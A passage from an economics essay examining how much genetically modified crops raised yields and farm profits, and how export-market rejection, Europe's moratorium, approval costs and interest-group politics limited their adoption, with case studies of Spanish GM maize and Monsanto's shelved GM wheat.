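However, countries with similar past trends may not gain equally from GM crops. Two countries' maize yields could grow at the same rate for decades even though only one loses a fifth of its crop to insects every year. That country's government would have more reason to approve insect-resistant maize, and its yields would rise more if it did. The method would measure that gain correctly but overstate what the other country could expect. Adjusting for frost and income solves only part of the problem, because pests also vary between countries that are equally warm and poor.

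Governments also approve GM crops one at a time. India allows GM cotton, the crop with the largest estimated gains, but not GM maize, so expected gains may have influenced which crops governments approved.

Africa seems to be evidence against this kind of selection. If governments had approved GM crops wherever they would pay most, African governments should have been among the first to approve them, but most have kept their bans. This argument is partly circular, because the large gains estimated for Africa are extrapolated from countries that approved the crops, few of which are African. Hansen and Wingender also had only about 40 cases, so they had to assume that frost changes the effect equally for all four crops. The $39 billion therefore seems fairly reliable as a measure of extra harvest, but the $69 billion could be much too high or much too low.

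### More grain per hectare, or more hectares?

Scheitrum, Schaefer and Nes (2020), in *Realized and potential global production effects from genetic engineering*, used a different method and reached similar totals. They estimated that GM crops generated about $57 billion in farm revenue in 2016 and that widespread approval could add $65 billion, so farmers had realized 47 percent of the potential revenue. But according to Hansen and Wingender, Scheitrum and colleagues found no significant effect on yields. The extra output came from farmers harvesting more land.

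A higher yield on the same field is close to a pure gain, but a farmer who plants soybeans on another field gives up whatever that field produced before. So if Scheitrum and colleagues are right about yields, their $57 billion overstates how much better off GM crops made farmers.

Hansen and Wingender also found that the harvested area of GM crops grew by about half relative to other crops in the ten years after approval. But this growth had begun before approval and mostly continued at the same pace. Only soybean area seemed to grow faster after approval, and Chinese demand was another likely cause. China imported no soybeans in 1995 and now buys about a third of world production, partly because it taxes imported soybeans at 3 percent and imported cereals at 65 percent. Hansen and Wingender also didn't count countries as approving if GM crops were legal on paper but effectively banned. Scheitrum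 and colleagues did count them, which would hide part of any effect on yields.

A more recent estimate falls in between. Huang and You (2024), in *The Unexpected Impact of Genetically Modified Crops on Global Carbon Emissions*, used data on 145 countries from 1985 to 2018 and found that GM varieties raised yields by 13.8 percent and harvested area by 15.0 percent, which together would raise output by about 31 percent. They also found that farmers used 23.3 percent more fertilizer per hectare. If so, farmers paid for part of the extra harvest in fertilizer, an expense that Hansen and Wingender don't subtract from the $39 billion.

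Skeptics cite the US figures most. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined American yields of maize, cotton and soybean from 1980 to 2011. It reported in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) that yields had risen no faster after GM seed arrived than before. This agrees with Hansen and Wingender on maize and soybean, but not on cotton. A national trend has no comparison group, so GM seed could in principle have offset a slowdown in ordinary breeding, but the committee looked for signs of one and found none. It also noted that GM traits could benefit farmers without changing the yield trend.

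The table also includes *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014), a review of farm-level studies.

| Source | Evidence | Effect on yields | Effect on harvested area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Wingender | 120 countries, 1986–2019 | +40% after ten years | No clear effect |
| Scheitrum and colleagues | Comparison of countries | Not significant | Large increase |
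| Huang and You | 145 countries, 1985–2018 | +13.8% | +15.0% |
| National Academies | US yield trends, 1980–2011 | No visible change | Not estimated |
| Klümper and Qaim | 147 farm and field studies | +22% | Not estimated |

All three country comparisons imply that GM seed increased output, but they differ mainly on how. This difference matters less for demand pull than for the environment, because farmers expand a crop only if they expect it to be profitable.

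### What farmers kept

Klümper and Qaim came closest to measuring earnings. They combined 147 studies that compared GM and ordinary crops on particular farms or plots. On average, farmers who grew GM crops used 37 percent less pesticide, harvested 22 percent more and made 68 percent more profit. Profit is revenue minus costs such as seed, sprays and labor, so it already accounts for the higher price of GM seed.

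Profit rose much more than yield because farming has thin margins. Suppose a farmer sells a crop for $100 and spends $70 growing it, for a profit of $30. With GM crops, the farmer sells $122 worth. Klümper and Qaim found that production costs rose by about 3 percent, an increase too small to distinguish from zero, so the farmer spends about $72 and profit rises to $50, or by two-thirds.

Profit gains were about 60 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones. The evidence of higher profits was much stronger for insect-resistant crops than for weedkiller-tolerant ones. The average gain for weedkiller-tolerant crops was 64 percent, but that estimate came from only nine datasets, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a 25 percent fall in profit to a 153 percent rise. The profit evidence is weakest for soybeans, the most widely planted GM crop, because their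 main engineered trait is weedkiller tolerance.

Klümper and Qaim found that industry funding made no significant difference to the results, although critics often suspect that seed companies paid for the favorable studies. Studies in peer-reviewed journals reported yield gains 12 percentage points higher than other studies. Klümper and Qaim think this is because some of the unpublished reports, including ones by campaign groups, fall short of scientific standards, though journals might also prefer striking results.

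The 22 percent may be somewhat too high, because good farmers tend to adopt new seed first and would have had better harvests anyway. Klümper and Qaim found that yield gains were about 7 percentage points lower in field trials, where researchers manage both kinds of crop, than in farm surveys. They attribute the gap to lighter pest damage on well-run test plots, but better farmers adopting first would also produce it.

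That is still less than half of the 50 percent that Hansen and Wingender's results imply for land under GM seed. Their average gives a small, poor cotton-growing country as much weight as the United States, which partly explains the difference. Farm comparisons can also miss benefits to neighbors, whose ordinary crops suffer less when GM crops reduce local insect numbers. But other evidence supports the smaller number, at least for maize. In their 2026 review, Barbosa and colleagues put the average gain at about 10 percent for insect-resistant maize and about 25 percent for insect-resistant cotton, and warn that early benefits can fade as pests and weeds adapt. In China, which is now expanding GM maize, the crop yields 5.6 to 11.6 percent more than ordinary maize, according to Feed Strategy's *Global food supply disruptions accelerate GMO adoption*. Hansen and Wingender's 64 percent for maize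 in a country like India is therefore probably near the top of the plausible range.

### When a bigger harvest lowers the price

One farmer can grow more maize without affecting its price, but a large increase in the world's harvest lowers it. Hansen and Wingender estimate that the world would have grown 28 percent more maize in 2019 without bans, and they value the extra maize at the price farmers actually received. If the larger harvest had lowered the price by 22 percent, maize farmers as a group would have earned no more than they did, because 1.28 × 0.78 is almost 1. Livestock farmers and consumers would have benefited instead.

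A fall of that size is plausible. Taheripour, Mahaffey and Tyner (2015), in *Evaluation of Economic, Land Use, and Land Use Emission Impacts*, modeled what would happen if American farmers had to give up GM maize, soybean and cotton. Based on earlier research, they assumed that US maize yields would fall by 5 to 17 percent and soybean yields by 0 to 10 percent. In the model, the price of maize rose by as much as 28 percent, and Americans paid $14 billion to $24 billion more for food each year. These assumptions are more favorable to GM crops than the National Academies' findings, but the results illustrate how strongly prices can respond when one large country's harvest changes.

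Seed companies and grain buyers would want bans on GM crops lifted, but the prospect of lower prices gives farmers who already grow these crops a reason to prefer that the bans stay. A farmer in Iowa who already grows GM maize gains nothing from an end to Africa's bans, and loses if the extra harvest lowers world prices. Hansen and Wingender make a similar point about China, whose ban on growing GM soybeans gave farmers in the Americas an advantage in selling soybeans there.

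A team at North Dakota State University is building a model in which prices, land use and trade all adjust, which could in principle be used to estimate what the bans cost. *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (Barbosa, Han and colleagues, 2025), presented in December 2025, gives preliminary results comparing a world without GM crops to one in which every country allows farmers to grow and import them. The model doesn't yet include today's bans, so the results don't show how much of the gain the bans prevent.

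The preliminary results suggest that a large gain in potential maize yield can lead to a much smaller increase in production. Barbosa and colleagues assume, based on crop science, that GM maize suffers 87 percent less damage from pests and 90 percent less from weeds. This raises the world's potential maize yield, the most that the land could produce, by 39 to 46 percent. But once farmers and buyers have adjusted, the world grows only 1.2 percent more maize, and the price falls by about 1.5 percent. Soybean production rises by 14 percent and cotton production by 11 percent. Consumers worldwide are better off, while farmers' wages rise slightly in the United States and fall by 2.6 percent in Brazil.

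The small figure for maize is hard to trust because the model does not yet include animal feed, one of the crop's main uses. It is still a reason not to treat Hansen and Wingender's 28 percent as a forecast. They estimate how much more maize farmers could have grown on the same land, but farmers who can't sell that much maize will grow something else. China's move to nationwide planting of GM maize and soybeans may soon provide real evidence on prices, though Qin and Merel (2026), in *From Trials to Commercialization*, say economists have barely studied its effect on world markets.

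### Spain, a GM grower inside the European Union

Spanish farmers have grown GM maize since 1998. They are under the same EU rules on labeling and imports as their neighbors, most of whom are not allowed to grow it. The maize, MON810, makes a protein that kills corn borers, caterpillars that tunnel into the plant. It is the only GM crop the EU allows farmers to grow. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a US Department of Agriculture report, expected Spanish farmers to plant almost 70,000 hectares of it in 2025, about 95 percent of the EU's total. Portugal accounts for the rest.

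Spanish farmers seem to buy the seed to protect their maize from corn borers. Clop-Gallart, Estruch-Bosch and colleagues (2026), in *The opinions of first adopters in the introduction of Bt maize*, analyzed interviews from 2008 and 2009 with 170 maize farmers in the Ebro Valley, in the northeast. The odds of growing GM maize were at least 44 times higher for farmers in areas with corn borers than for other farmers. That number is probably inflated, because the researchers identified such areas by asking farmers whether they knew of corn borers nearby, and people who buy borer-resistant seed are likely to know. But the link is consistent with where the crop is planted, since about three-quarters of Spain's GM maize grows in the regions around the Ebro, where the insect is a permanent problem.

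GM maize brought farmers moderate gains. *Bt Corn in Spain* (2008) compared farmers in three provinces from 2002 to 2004 and found yield effects that ranged from none to significantly positive. Growers of GM maize used less pesticide and earned more per hectare than otherwise similar neighbors who did not grow it. Another study that the National Academies reviewed found no difference in yields between GM and conventional maize in Spain. *Twenty-one years of using insect resistant (GM) maize in Spain and Portugal* (Brookes, 2019) was more favorable, reporting an average yield gain of 11.5 percent.

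Brookes, a consultant at PG Economics, also provides figures for working out how much farmers and seed companies each gained. Between 1998 and 2018, farmers in the two countries planted 1.65 million hectares of GM maize and earned €285.4 million more than they would have with ordinary seed, or about €173 per hectare. They gained €4.95 for every extra euro they spent on seed, so they must have spent about €58 million extra, or €35 per hectare. Over 21 years, this comes to less than €3 million a year for everyone who developed and sold the seed, before their own costs, so seed companies had little financial reason to fight for GM maize even where it was legal and popular.

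Sales have fallen since then. ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013) reported 138,543 hectares in 2013, twice the area expected for 2025. Guerrero attributes the weak sales partly to water shortages and to more profitable crops such as nuts, which have reduced Spain's total maize area. Sales are also weak because most food manufacturers avoid GM ingredients so that they don't have to label them. This leaves animal feed as the only outlet for GM maize, and feed maize sells for less than maize for human food.

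The third reason is the restriction on newer products. Guerrero calls MON810 obsolete and thinks farmers outside the corn borer areas might want GM maize if the EU approved other traits. But Monsanto, which developed MON810, announced in 2013 that it would stop seeking permission to grow new GM crops in the EU, because the EU was "effectively a conventional seed market". Spain's sales are therefore a low estimate of what GM maize would earn there without restrictions.

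The Spanish results could overstate the gains from MON810 itself in the rest of the EU, since few places have such a severe corn borer problem. If farmers in another member state planted 300,000 hectares with the same success, they would gain about €52 million a year and pay about €10 million extra for seed. Those sums would matter to the farmers, but a multinational seed company could easily decide that €10 million a year was not worth a long campaign for approval.

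## How closed export markets lowered the value of GM crops elsewhere

One country's restriction on a GM crop can also lower the crop's value in countries without the restriction. If foreign governments or companies reject the grain, farmers who export it may lose more from lower prices than they gain from a larger harvest. Farmers should be one of the main sources of demand pull, but these farmers then have good reason to want the seed kept off the market at home.

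### How a price discount cancels a yield gain

Suppose a GM seed raises a country's harvest by 10 percent, foreign buyers pay 30 percent less for GM grain, and buyers at home still pay the full price. If farmers export a share *x* of the crop, the seed multiplies their revenue by

1.10 × (1 − 0.30*x*)

Farmers' revenue rises by 4 percent when they export 18 percent of the crop and falls by 3 percent when they export 40 percent. They break even at about 30 percent.

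The yield gain and the discount are invented, but the export shares are real. *Market Risks of Genetically Modified Wheat* (Wisner, 2003) reports that exports made up about 18 percent of demand for US maize and 40 percent of demand for US spring wheat. With the same yield gain and the same foreign discount, GM seed could therefore make money for maize growers and lose money for wheat growers.

The example understates the loss from GM wheat, because grain that foreign buyers refuse is sold at home and pushes down the price there. Wisner, an economist at Iowa State University, thought that up to 30 to 50 percent of foreign sales of US spring wheat, or 12 to 20 percent of total demand, would be at risk if some farmers began growing a GM variety. He expected the surplus to push the price of spring wheat down to that of animal feed, about a third below its recent average. Farmers would need a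 50 percent gain in yield to make up for that drop.

Farmers who grew ordinary wheat would suffer too, unless grain companies could keep it apart from GM wheat. Wisner found estimates of the cost ranging from less than 4 cents a bushel to 70 cents or more, and fewer than 5 percent of US grain elevators, the depots that collect and store the crop, could do it. A foreign miller could avoid the expense by buying from a country that grew no GM wheat. WORC's *Review of Potential Market Impacts*, from a network of farm and community groups in the western United States, cites an argument by the economists Hartley Furtan and Richard Gray that GM wheat would create a market for "lemons", in which buyers who can't cheaply tell the two kinds apart treat all of a country's wheat as the kind they don't want.

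One farmer's interest therefore differs from that of farmers as a group. If the price has already fallen by a third, a farmer with GM seed earns 73 percent of the old revenue (1.10 × 2/3) and a neighbor without it earns 67 percent. Each farmer does better by planting the seed, whatever the others do, but all of them would do better if nobody planted it. A farmer could sensibly campaign against a GM crop and then grow it once it was on sale. The rapid adoption of GM maize and soybeans in the Americas is therefore better evidence that each farmer did better by planting the seed than that farmers as a group came out ahead.

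### What Europe's moratorium did to trade

From late 1998 to April 2004, the EU approved almost no new GM crops for growing, import or sale. Jackson and Anderson (2005) report in *What's behind GM food trade disputes?* that the US share of EU maize imports fell from 64 percent just before this moratorium to 2 percent in 1999–2001. Over the same period, Canada's share of EU imports of canola, a type of rapeseed, fell from 54 percent to zero.

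Jackson and Anderson's figures only partly support their claim that countries growing GM crops lost these sales to countries that didn't. Argentina was one of the three main growers of GM food crops, yet its share of EU maize imports rose from 18 to 72 percent. The United States still supplied 42 percent of the EU's soybean imports, down from 60 percent. The moratorium seems to have reduced sales of some crops and varieties much more than others, so an exporter could lose all of a market or almost none of it, depending on what its farmers had planted.

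Losing an export market completely did not always matter much. The EU bought less than 4 percent of the maize traded worldwide and grew almost all of its own canola. After their European sales disappeared, American farmers kept planting GM maize and Canadian farmers kept planting GM canola. The EU's restrictions lowered the value of GM seed for these crops but did not come close to eliminating it.

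An exporter could gain sales in the EU by not growing GM canola. Australia had sold no canola there in the mid-1990s, but it supplied 22 percent of the EU's canola imports by 1999–2001. However, Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, cite an estimate that Australia's delay in allowing GM canola cost the country 485 million Australian dollars.

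Some countries that exported little of the crop in question also feared losing European customers. According to Jackson and Anderson, China gave this fear as its reason for hesitating over GM food crops, after the EU rejected Chinese soy sauce in 1999 because it might have contained American GM soybeans. Zambia and Zimbabwe gave a similar reason for not wanting American GM maize as food aid in 2002 and 2003. Jackson and Anderson call these reasons "ostensible", and a government may well prefer to blame foreign customers for a decision it made on other grounds.

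### Why Monsanto gave up on GM wheat

In 1997 Monsanto began developing a spring wheat that tolerated its weedkiller Roundup, and in May 2004 it shelved the project. In its announcement, republished in SeedQuest's *Monsanto to realign research portfolio, development of Roundup Ready wheat deferred* (2004), the company gave commercial reasons, saying that North American farmers were planting nearly 25 percent less spring wheat than in 1997 and that the trait would have helped only some of the remaining growers. According to a news report reposted by IATP, a farm policy group, a Monsanto executive told reporters that economic opportunity was responsible "first and foremost".

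On this account, GM wheat failed because it was worth little to farmers. But Monsanto had an interest in playing down its customers' hostility. Six months earlier, Wisner had reported that the company didn't expect to sell the wheat right away, even if regulators approved it, because it was unsure whether export markets would accept it. By 2004, Monsanto was spending less than $5 million a year of its $500 million research budget on wheat. That could mean the crop had never looked promising, or that the company had already cut back because it expected buyers to refuse it.

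Wheat was also more exposed to rejection abroad than the GM crops that had succeeded. Most GM maize and soybeans become animal feed, oil or sweeteners, which foreign rules on labeling GM food often did not cover. People eat wheat directly, and at least 37 countries required labels on food with detectable GM ingredients above a set level. American farmers grew only 8 percent of the world's wheat, so foreign millers could easily buy elsewhere. By contrast, Jackson and Anderson put the combined share of the United States, Canada and Argentina in world maize exports at 80 percent. They suggest that seed companies started with maize and soybeans partly because approval in just a few countries opened up much of the market.

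Import rules and buyers' refusals both threatened American wheat exports, and their effects are hard to separate. The EU had not approved the GM wheat, so a shipment of ordinary wheat containing traces of it risked rejection. About two-thirds of US exports of durum, the wheat used for pasta, went to the EU. But Wisner reports that Britain's largest milling company would not buy GM wheat while its consumers objected, and that the head of Italy's largest saw no reason to buy from any area that grew it. EU approval would not have changed either company's reasoning. Labeling rules made it easier for shoppers to refuse GM food, however, so the companies' refusals also depended partly on law.

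The Canadian Wheat Board, which sold western Canada's wheat abroad, also opposed the release. Its *Biotechnology position statement* sets conditions including wide acceptance by buyers, a working system for separating the grain, and a benefit to farmers' incomes. In the statement, the board also complains that Canada had no procedure for blocking a safe variety that would harm the market.

Berwald, Carter and Gruère (2006), in *Rejecting New Technology*, nevertheless blame Canadian regulation. Monsanto had promised the American wheat industry that it would release the seed in both countries at once or in neither. Canada had strict rules on new wheat varieties and the United States had almost none, so on their account Canada's bias against new varieties blocked the seed in both countries. They conclude that North America gave up substantial gains. The Board and Berwald and colleagues may both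 be right, since Canada judged new varieties on baking quality, field performance and disease resistance, and officials could have been demanding about those without mentioning exports. But American growers had little reason to insist on Monsanto's promise of a joint release unless they were afraid of losing customers to Canada.

Estimates of farm revenue also support the export explanation. Monsanto claimed that the seed could raise yields by 5 to 15 percent. A price fall of 5 to 13 percent would cancel that gain, and Wisner expected a fall of 33 percent. His forecast was never tested and may have been far too pessimistic. But even if the price had fallen by a third of that, or 11 percent, a farmer with a 10 percent yield gain would have lost about 2 percent of revenue, before counting any savings on weed control. Growers without serious weed problems would have lost 11 percent and gained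 nothing. Foreign refusal was therefore probably enough to stop the wheat by itself, though the shrinking acreage made it easier for Monsanto to abandon it.

In 2009 wheat groups in the United States, Canada and Australia agreed to work toward introducing GM wheat at the same time. If all the big exporters introduced it together, foreign millers would have fewer places to buy non-GM wheat, and no country would lose its customers by going first. The Canadian Wheat Board still wanted assurances that overseas markets would accept the crop, according to Nickel's *Canadian Wheat Board cautious about GM wheat* (2009).

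### Potatoes, soybeans and drought-tolerant wheat

Other withdrawals had a different mix of causes. Monsanto's beetle-resistant potato was useful to farmers with beetles in their fields, but sales ended because private buyers refused it.

According to Hansen and Wingender, Mexican legislators permitted GM soybeans in 2012 but quickly withdrew the permission because honey producers feared for their exports to the EU. Bees can carry pollen from a GM field into honey, so the producers stood to lose sales without gaining anything from better soybeans. They may have feared EU rules, European honey companies, or both. Hansen and Wingender give no indication that the soybeans would have been useless to the farmers who wanted to grow them. A small group of exporters with a lot to lose seems to have had more influence than those farmers, much as car dealers have prevailed over manufacturers in many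 US states.

HB4, a drought-tolerant wheat that did well in Argentine field trials, could provide another test of the export explanation. In December 2025 Barbosa and colleagues counted only two countries that allowed farmers to grow any GM wheat and seven that allowed imports, compared with 21 and 31 for GM maize. Each new import approval opens a market legally, but private buyers can still refuse the wheat. If farmers plant much more HB4 after their main customers' governments approve it, the lack of approval was holding it back. If they don't, millers' refusals or a disappointing benefit on the farm would be more likely explanations. Drought tolerance helps mainly in dry years, so a couple of wet seasons could hide a real benefit.

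### Cotton and maize

Cotton is the best comparison for GM food crops because people don't eat the fiber, so farmers can export it without the food or feed approvals that GM maize needs. Those approvals still matter for cottonseed, which companies press for oil and farmers feed to cattle. If closed food markets are what hold GM maize back, GM cotton should have realized much more of its potential than maize has.

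Hansen and Wingender's estimates for 2019 fit this prediction. Overall, about a third of the potential was realized, and the last column of the table shows the share for each crop.

| Crop | Output lost without GM seed | Output added without bans | Share of potential realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 33% | 13% | 72% |
| Soybean | 5% | 4% | 56% |
| Maize | 7% | 28% | 20% |
| Rapeseed | 2% | 26% | 7% |

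Hansen and Wingender attribute the gap between cotton and maize to regulation. The main alternative explanation is that GM seed works better in cotton. Insects do more damage to cotton than to the other three crops, and most countries that grow it were poor and had inefficient pest control before GM seed arrived. This helps explain why GM seed added so much more to the cotton harvest, but it doesn't directly explain why cotton has realized a larger share of its potential, because more effective seed would raise both the gains farmers have made and the gains they have missed.

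Pest damage could still matter indirectly, by giving governments a stronger reason to approve GM cotton. Geography also matters, because the largest potential gains in maize are in warm, poor countries that ban the seed. Soybeans are a food and feed crop that depends heavily on exports, yet they have realized over half of their potential, probably because farmers grow most of them in the Americas, where governments approved the seed early.

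A harder problem is that cotton differs from maize in two ways at once. Foreign governments don't restrict the fiber, and people at home don't object to it because they don't eat it. If Indians or Kenyans dislike the idea of GM food, their governments may ban GM maize and allow GM cotton even if no foreign customer cares. The comparison is therefore good evidence that rules and attitudes about food have held GM maize back, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from export markets.

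India's policy suggests that domestic reasons are often enough for a government to keep out a GM crop. India allows GM cotton but not GM maize. *Estimating the Global Economic Effects of GMOs* (Anderson, Nielsen and colleagues, 2001) notes that Indian farmers sell virtually all their maize and oilseeds at home. A closed European market would therefore cost them almost nothing. China also allowed GM cotton long before it moved to allow GM maize and soybeans, even though it exported very little food, mostly to East Asia. Jackson and Anderson suggest that the Chinese government may have been waiting until its own scientists had GM varieties ready, so that farmers wouldn't have to pay foreign companies.

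The export explanation is more plausible for African countries that sell food to Europe. Hansen and Wingender write that many of them ban GM crops with those exports in mind. But the trade models suggest that these countries lose more from the bans than they gain by protecting the exports.

### Trade models that find only a small loss

The Australian economist Kym Anderson and several co-authors estimated how much European import limits cost other countries. Like the team at North Dakota State University, they model the whole world economy. They assume that GM seed makes certain crops cheaper to grow in certain countries, then compare the results with and without a European ban.

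In the 2001 study, GM seed cuts the cost of growing maize and soybeans by 5 percent in the countries that adopt it, and the world gains $9.9 billion a year. If Western Europe bans imports of these crops from those countries, the gain falls to $3.4 billion. But Europe itself bears almost the entire loss, going from a gain of $2 billion to a loss of $4.3 billion, because it has to grow oilseeds that it used to import cheaply. (These figures assume that Europeans don't mind eating GM food. If they do, the ban is worth something to them.)

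Jackson and Anderson's model gives a similar result. When the United States, Canada and Argentina adopt GM maize, soybeans and canola, a European moratorium reduces the annual gain to the world outside the EU from about $2.02 billion to $1.90 billion, or by 6 percent. When China and India also adopt GM crops, including rice and wheat, the moratorium reduces China's gain from $841 million to $833 million and India's from $669 million to $654 million.

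*Economic Impacts of Policies Affecting Crop Biotechnology and Trade* (Anderson 2010) applies the same approach to developing countries in Asia and Africa. It finds that EU limits reduce their potential gains "only very slightly", and that a country loses far more than it saves by keeping GM crops out to protect its European sales. *Some Implications of GM Food Technology Policies for Sub-Saharan Africa* (Anderson 2005) reached the same conclusion for that region.

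Much of the apparent conflict with the wheat story comes from differences in what each side counts and assumes, including the share of the crop exported. Most Asian and African countries eat nearly all the maize and rice they grow, so they are on the profitable side of the break-even point in the example above. The models find larger losses for big exporters. In Jackson and Anderson's results, the moratorium cuts the US gain by a third, from $939 million to $628 million, and Canada's by 90 percent, from $72 million to $7 million.

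The models also add up the gains and losses of everyone in a country, while Wisner looked at what growers would be paid. If exports fall and grain gets cheaper at home, growers lose, but livestock farmers and shoppers gain, and much of the effect cancels out in the national total. Jackson and Anderson, who estimate farm incomes separately, find that GM adoption lowers the real income of American farm households by 0.18 percent without a moratorium, because the larger harvest pushes down prices, and by 0.36 percent with one. For Canadian farm households, the loss grows from 0.26 to 0.57 percent. These losses are small, but the average farm household gets much of its income from other crops and off-farm jobs, so a family that grew mainly spring wheat could lose far more.

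Another assumption is about how easily buyers can separate GM grain from the rest. Anderson and colleagues also ran a second model in which every country can grow both kinds and sell them in separate markets. When European and rich Asian buyers turn against GM crops in this model, they buy the other kind, exporters send the GM grain elsewhere, and the world's gain falls only from $12 billion to $11 billion. This is reasonable if separation is cheap, but people feared that it wouldn't be for wheat. Wisner (2006), in *Update on Potential Market Impacts from Commercializing Round-Up Ready® Wheat*, still saw no technology that would make it much cheaper. Jackson and Anderson cite one estimate that keeping the grain apart could cost up to 15 percent of the farm price, which would make many GM varieties unprofitable, though others expect the cost to be tiny.

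Finally, in these models a European ban affects only the banned crops. They leave out losses to Mexico's honey producers, or to a durum grower whose Italian customers left because a neighbor had planted GM bread wheat. The models also assume that land and workers can move to other uses without cost, so they understate the harm of losing a market.

Judging by the models, most African and Asian governments probably exaggerate the risk of losing European sales, at least for staple crops that people eat at home. But if an African government bans GM maize because it overestimates how Europe would respond, the European restriction has still helped to lower the crop's earnings in Africa, even though very little trade was at stake.

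### Approval costs and the crops nobody developed

Jackson and Anderson concede that closing a large market also reduces companies' investment in new GM crops, which their model leaves out. This effect is slower than that of a refused shipment and harder to measure.

The cost of approval makes the problem worse. Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, in *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, say that getting a GM crop approved now costs more than $100 million. That figure may be too high for approval alone, because it comes from an industry report on the cost of researching and developing a trait. Ludlow and colleagues, who share an author with that paper, warn that estimates of approval costs need careful interpretation.

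Whatever the exact number, a fixed cost on this scale rules out small crops. Farmers in Spain and Portugal paid about €35 per hectare extra for GM maize seed. If we treat euros and dollars as roughly equal, a company charging that much would have to sell enough seed for 2.9 million hectares to bring in $100 million, before covering any other costs. That is far more than Spanish and Portuguese farmers planted in 21 years. At 100,000 hectares a year, it would take almost 29 years. GM maize covers about 60 million hectares a year worldwide, so a company can quickly recover the cost of getting a successful maize trait approved.

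This arithmetic helps explain why four crops account for nearly all GM production. Public institutions developed a few GM crops before 2000, including flax at the University of Saskatchewan and papaya at the US Department of Agriculture. Lubieniechi and colleagues argue that costs have since driven out public breeders and smaller companies. Canada has approved 147 novel crop varieties, a category that includes GM crops. Multinational companies developed 89 percent of them, and public breeders developed only one. However, public developers have brought smaller GM crops to farmers in some countries, including eggplant in Bangladesh and cowpeas in Nigeria.

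High approval costs and closed markets make each other worse, because a closed market leaves fewer hectares over which to spread the cost of approval, and each additional country whose approval an exporter needs adds to that cost. But crops grown on a small area would attract less investment under any rules, and Jackson and Anderson mention that maize, soybean and canola may have been the easiest to modify and to charge for. Regulation has therefore narrowed the range of GM crops less than the dominance of four crops suggests.

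Lubieniechi and colleagues report that GM crop research in the EU itself fell by 90 percent between 2010 and 2016, and that only five member states had open-field trials in 2017. The chemical company BASF got a GM potato approved there after 13 years of review, but withdrew it after two years of limited production. The fall in research came well after the moratorium ended in 2004, so the slow and unpredictable approvals that followed are a more likely cause than the moratorium. Some of the research may have moved to other continents, in which case the worldwide loss was smaller than Europe's.

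Both articles also report that the EU's share of global agricultural research spending fell from a third in 1995 to less than 8 percent by 2013 or 2014. Their source is an industry web page about chemical pesticides, so the figure may not tell us much about seeds. Both articles argue for looser regulation, and neither compares what happened in Europe with what would have happened under different rules.

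In 2005 Jackson and Anderson described GM wheat and rice as close to ready for release, but by 2019 no country grew either commercially. For wheat, the risk that foreign customers would refuse it is a large part of the explanation. China had GM rice varieties it could have released almost immediately, and that risk can't be a large part of why it didn't, because it exported very little food to anyone who might have refused it.

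## Whether low value explains Europe's restrictions on GM crops

Europe's restrictions lowered what GM crops earned on other continents. Whether the restrictions fit the demand-pull argument depends on how much Europeans themselves stood to gain from GM seed.

### How little Europe stood to gain

The first GM traits cut farmers' costs and crop losses. Shoppers got food that looked and tasted the same and was at best slightly cheaper, so even a mild worry about safety was reason enough to avoid it.

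European farmers also grew little of the crops concerned. Around 2000, according to Jackson and Anderson, the EU produced 6 percent of the world's maize and 1 percent of its soybeans, against 40 and 43 percent for the United States. They think GM seed would also be less profitable per hectare in Europe, because farms there are close together and would need more buffer zones to keep GM pollen away from other crops. Hansen and Wingender see no reason why it should be less profitable than in North America. Insect-resistant maize, at least, probably would be, since few parts of Europe have a severe corn borer problem.

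Jackson and Anderson's model of the world economy gives a rough estimate of the total. When the United States, Canada and Argentina adopt GM maize, soybeans and canola, the EU gains $267 million a year, mainly from cheaper imports. If European farmers adopt them too, the gain rises to $406 million. Growing the crops at home therefore adds only $139 million a year for the whole EU, or less than 40 cents per person.

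That number is low partly because Jackson and Anderson assumed that European farmers would plant GM varieties for only 15 percent of their maize and similar grains and 25 percent of their oilseeds, a third of the American rates. But even three times as much would be a small sum for an economy the size of the EU's. The estimate also leaves out GM wheat and any traits that companies might have developed for European conditions, so it covers only what Europe gave up at first.

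### Who gained from keeping GM crops out

Some economists explain the restrictions by who profited from them. Graff, Hochman and colleagues treat policy as a rational response to the pressures on policymakers. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues attribute the regulation of GM crops to conflicting interests and differences in political power in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (2015). On this view, Europe's restrictions lasted because the people who would have lost from GM crops had more political power than those who would have gained.

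Farmers are the most obvious group whose low gains from GM crops could explain Europe's restrictions. In an early paper, *Why Are US and EU Policies Toward GMOs So Different?*, Anderson and Jackson conclude that changes in producers' incomes help explain why the two policies differ. In their 2005 model, the real income of EU farm households falls by 0.03 percent when only American, Canadian and Argentine farmers adopt GM crops. It falls by 0.05 percent if EU farmers adopt them as well, because lower prices cancel out the gain from the larger harvest. If the EU instead bans GM crops and imports from the countries that grow them, farm households' real income rises by 0.74 percent. The ban works like a tariff, and the EU as a whole loses $3.1 billion a year.

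The 0.74 percent figure is probably much too high. Jackson and Anderson modeled the moratorium as a complete ban on maize, similar grains and oilseeds from all three countries, but the EU kept buying large amounts of American soybeans and Argentine maize. Lynch and Vogel (2001), in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, point out that Europe already grew nearly all the maize it needed and hardly any soybeans, so its farmers had few sales to win back from importers. Livestock farmers lost money if feed became more expensive.

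The farm explanation fits later policy even less well. The EU now allows imports of many GM crops for animal feed but lets its farmers grow only one. A government acting for its grain farmers would keep out the imports and allow the seed. At most, then, the model explains why many European farmers didn't fight very hard for GM crops. Jackson and Anderson conclude only that farmers would not have been unhappy with the policy, even if they had little influence on it.

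Pesticide makers also had a possible reason to want GM crops restricted, because a crop that kills insects needs less insecticide. But several of Europe's big pesticide companies, including Novartis, Rhône-Poulenc, AgrEvo and Zeneca, were also developing GM crops. According to Lynch and Vogel, European biotechnology companies wanted the loosest possible rules from the start and opposed mandatory labels. A company that sold both pesticides and GM seed might have lobbied less hard against the restrictions than one that sold only seed. That would help explain why the restrictions lasted, but it is a poor explanation of why governments imposed them.

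### Producers who wanted the technology and lost

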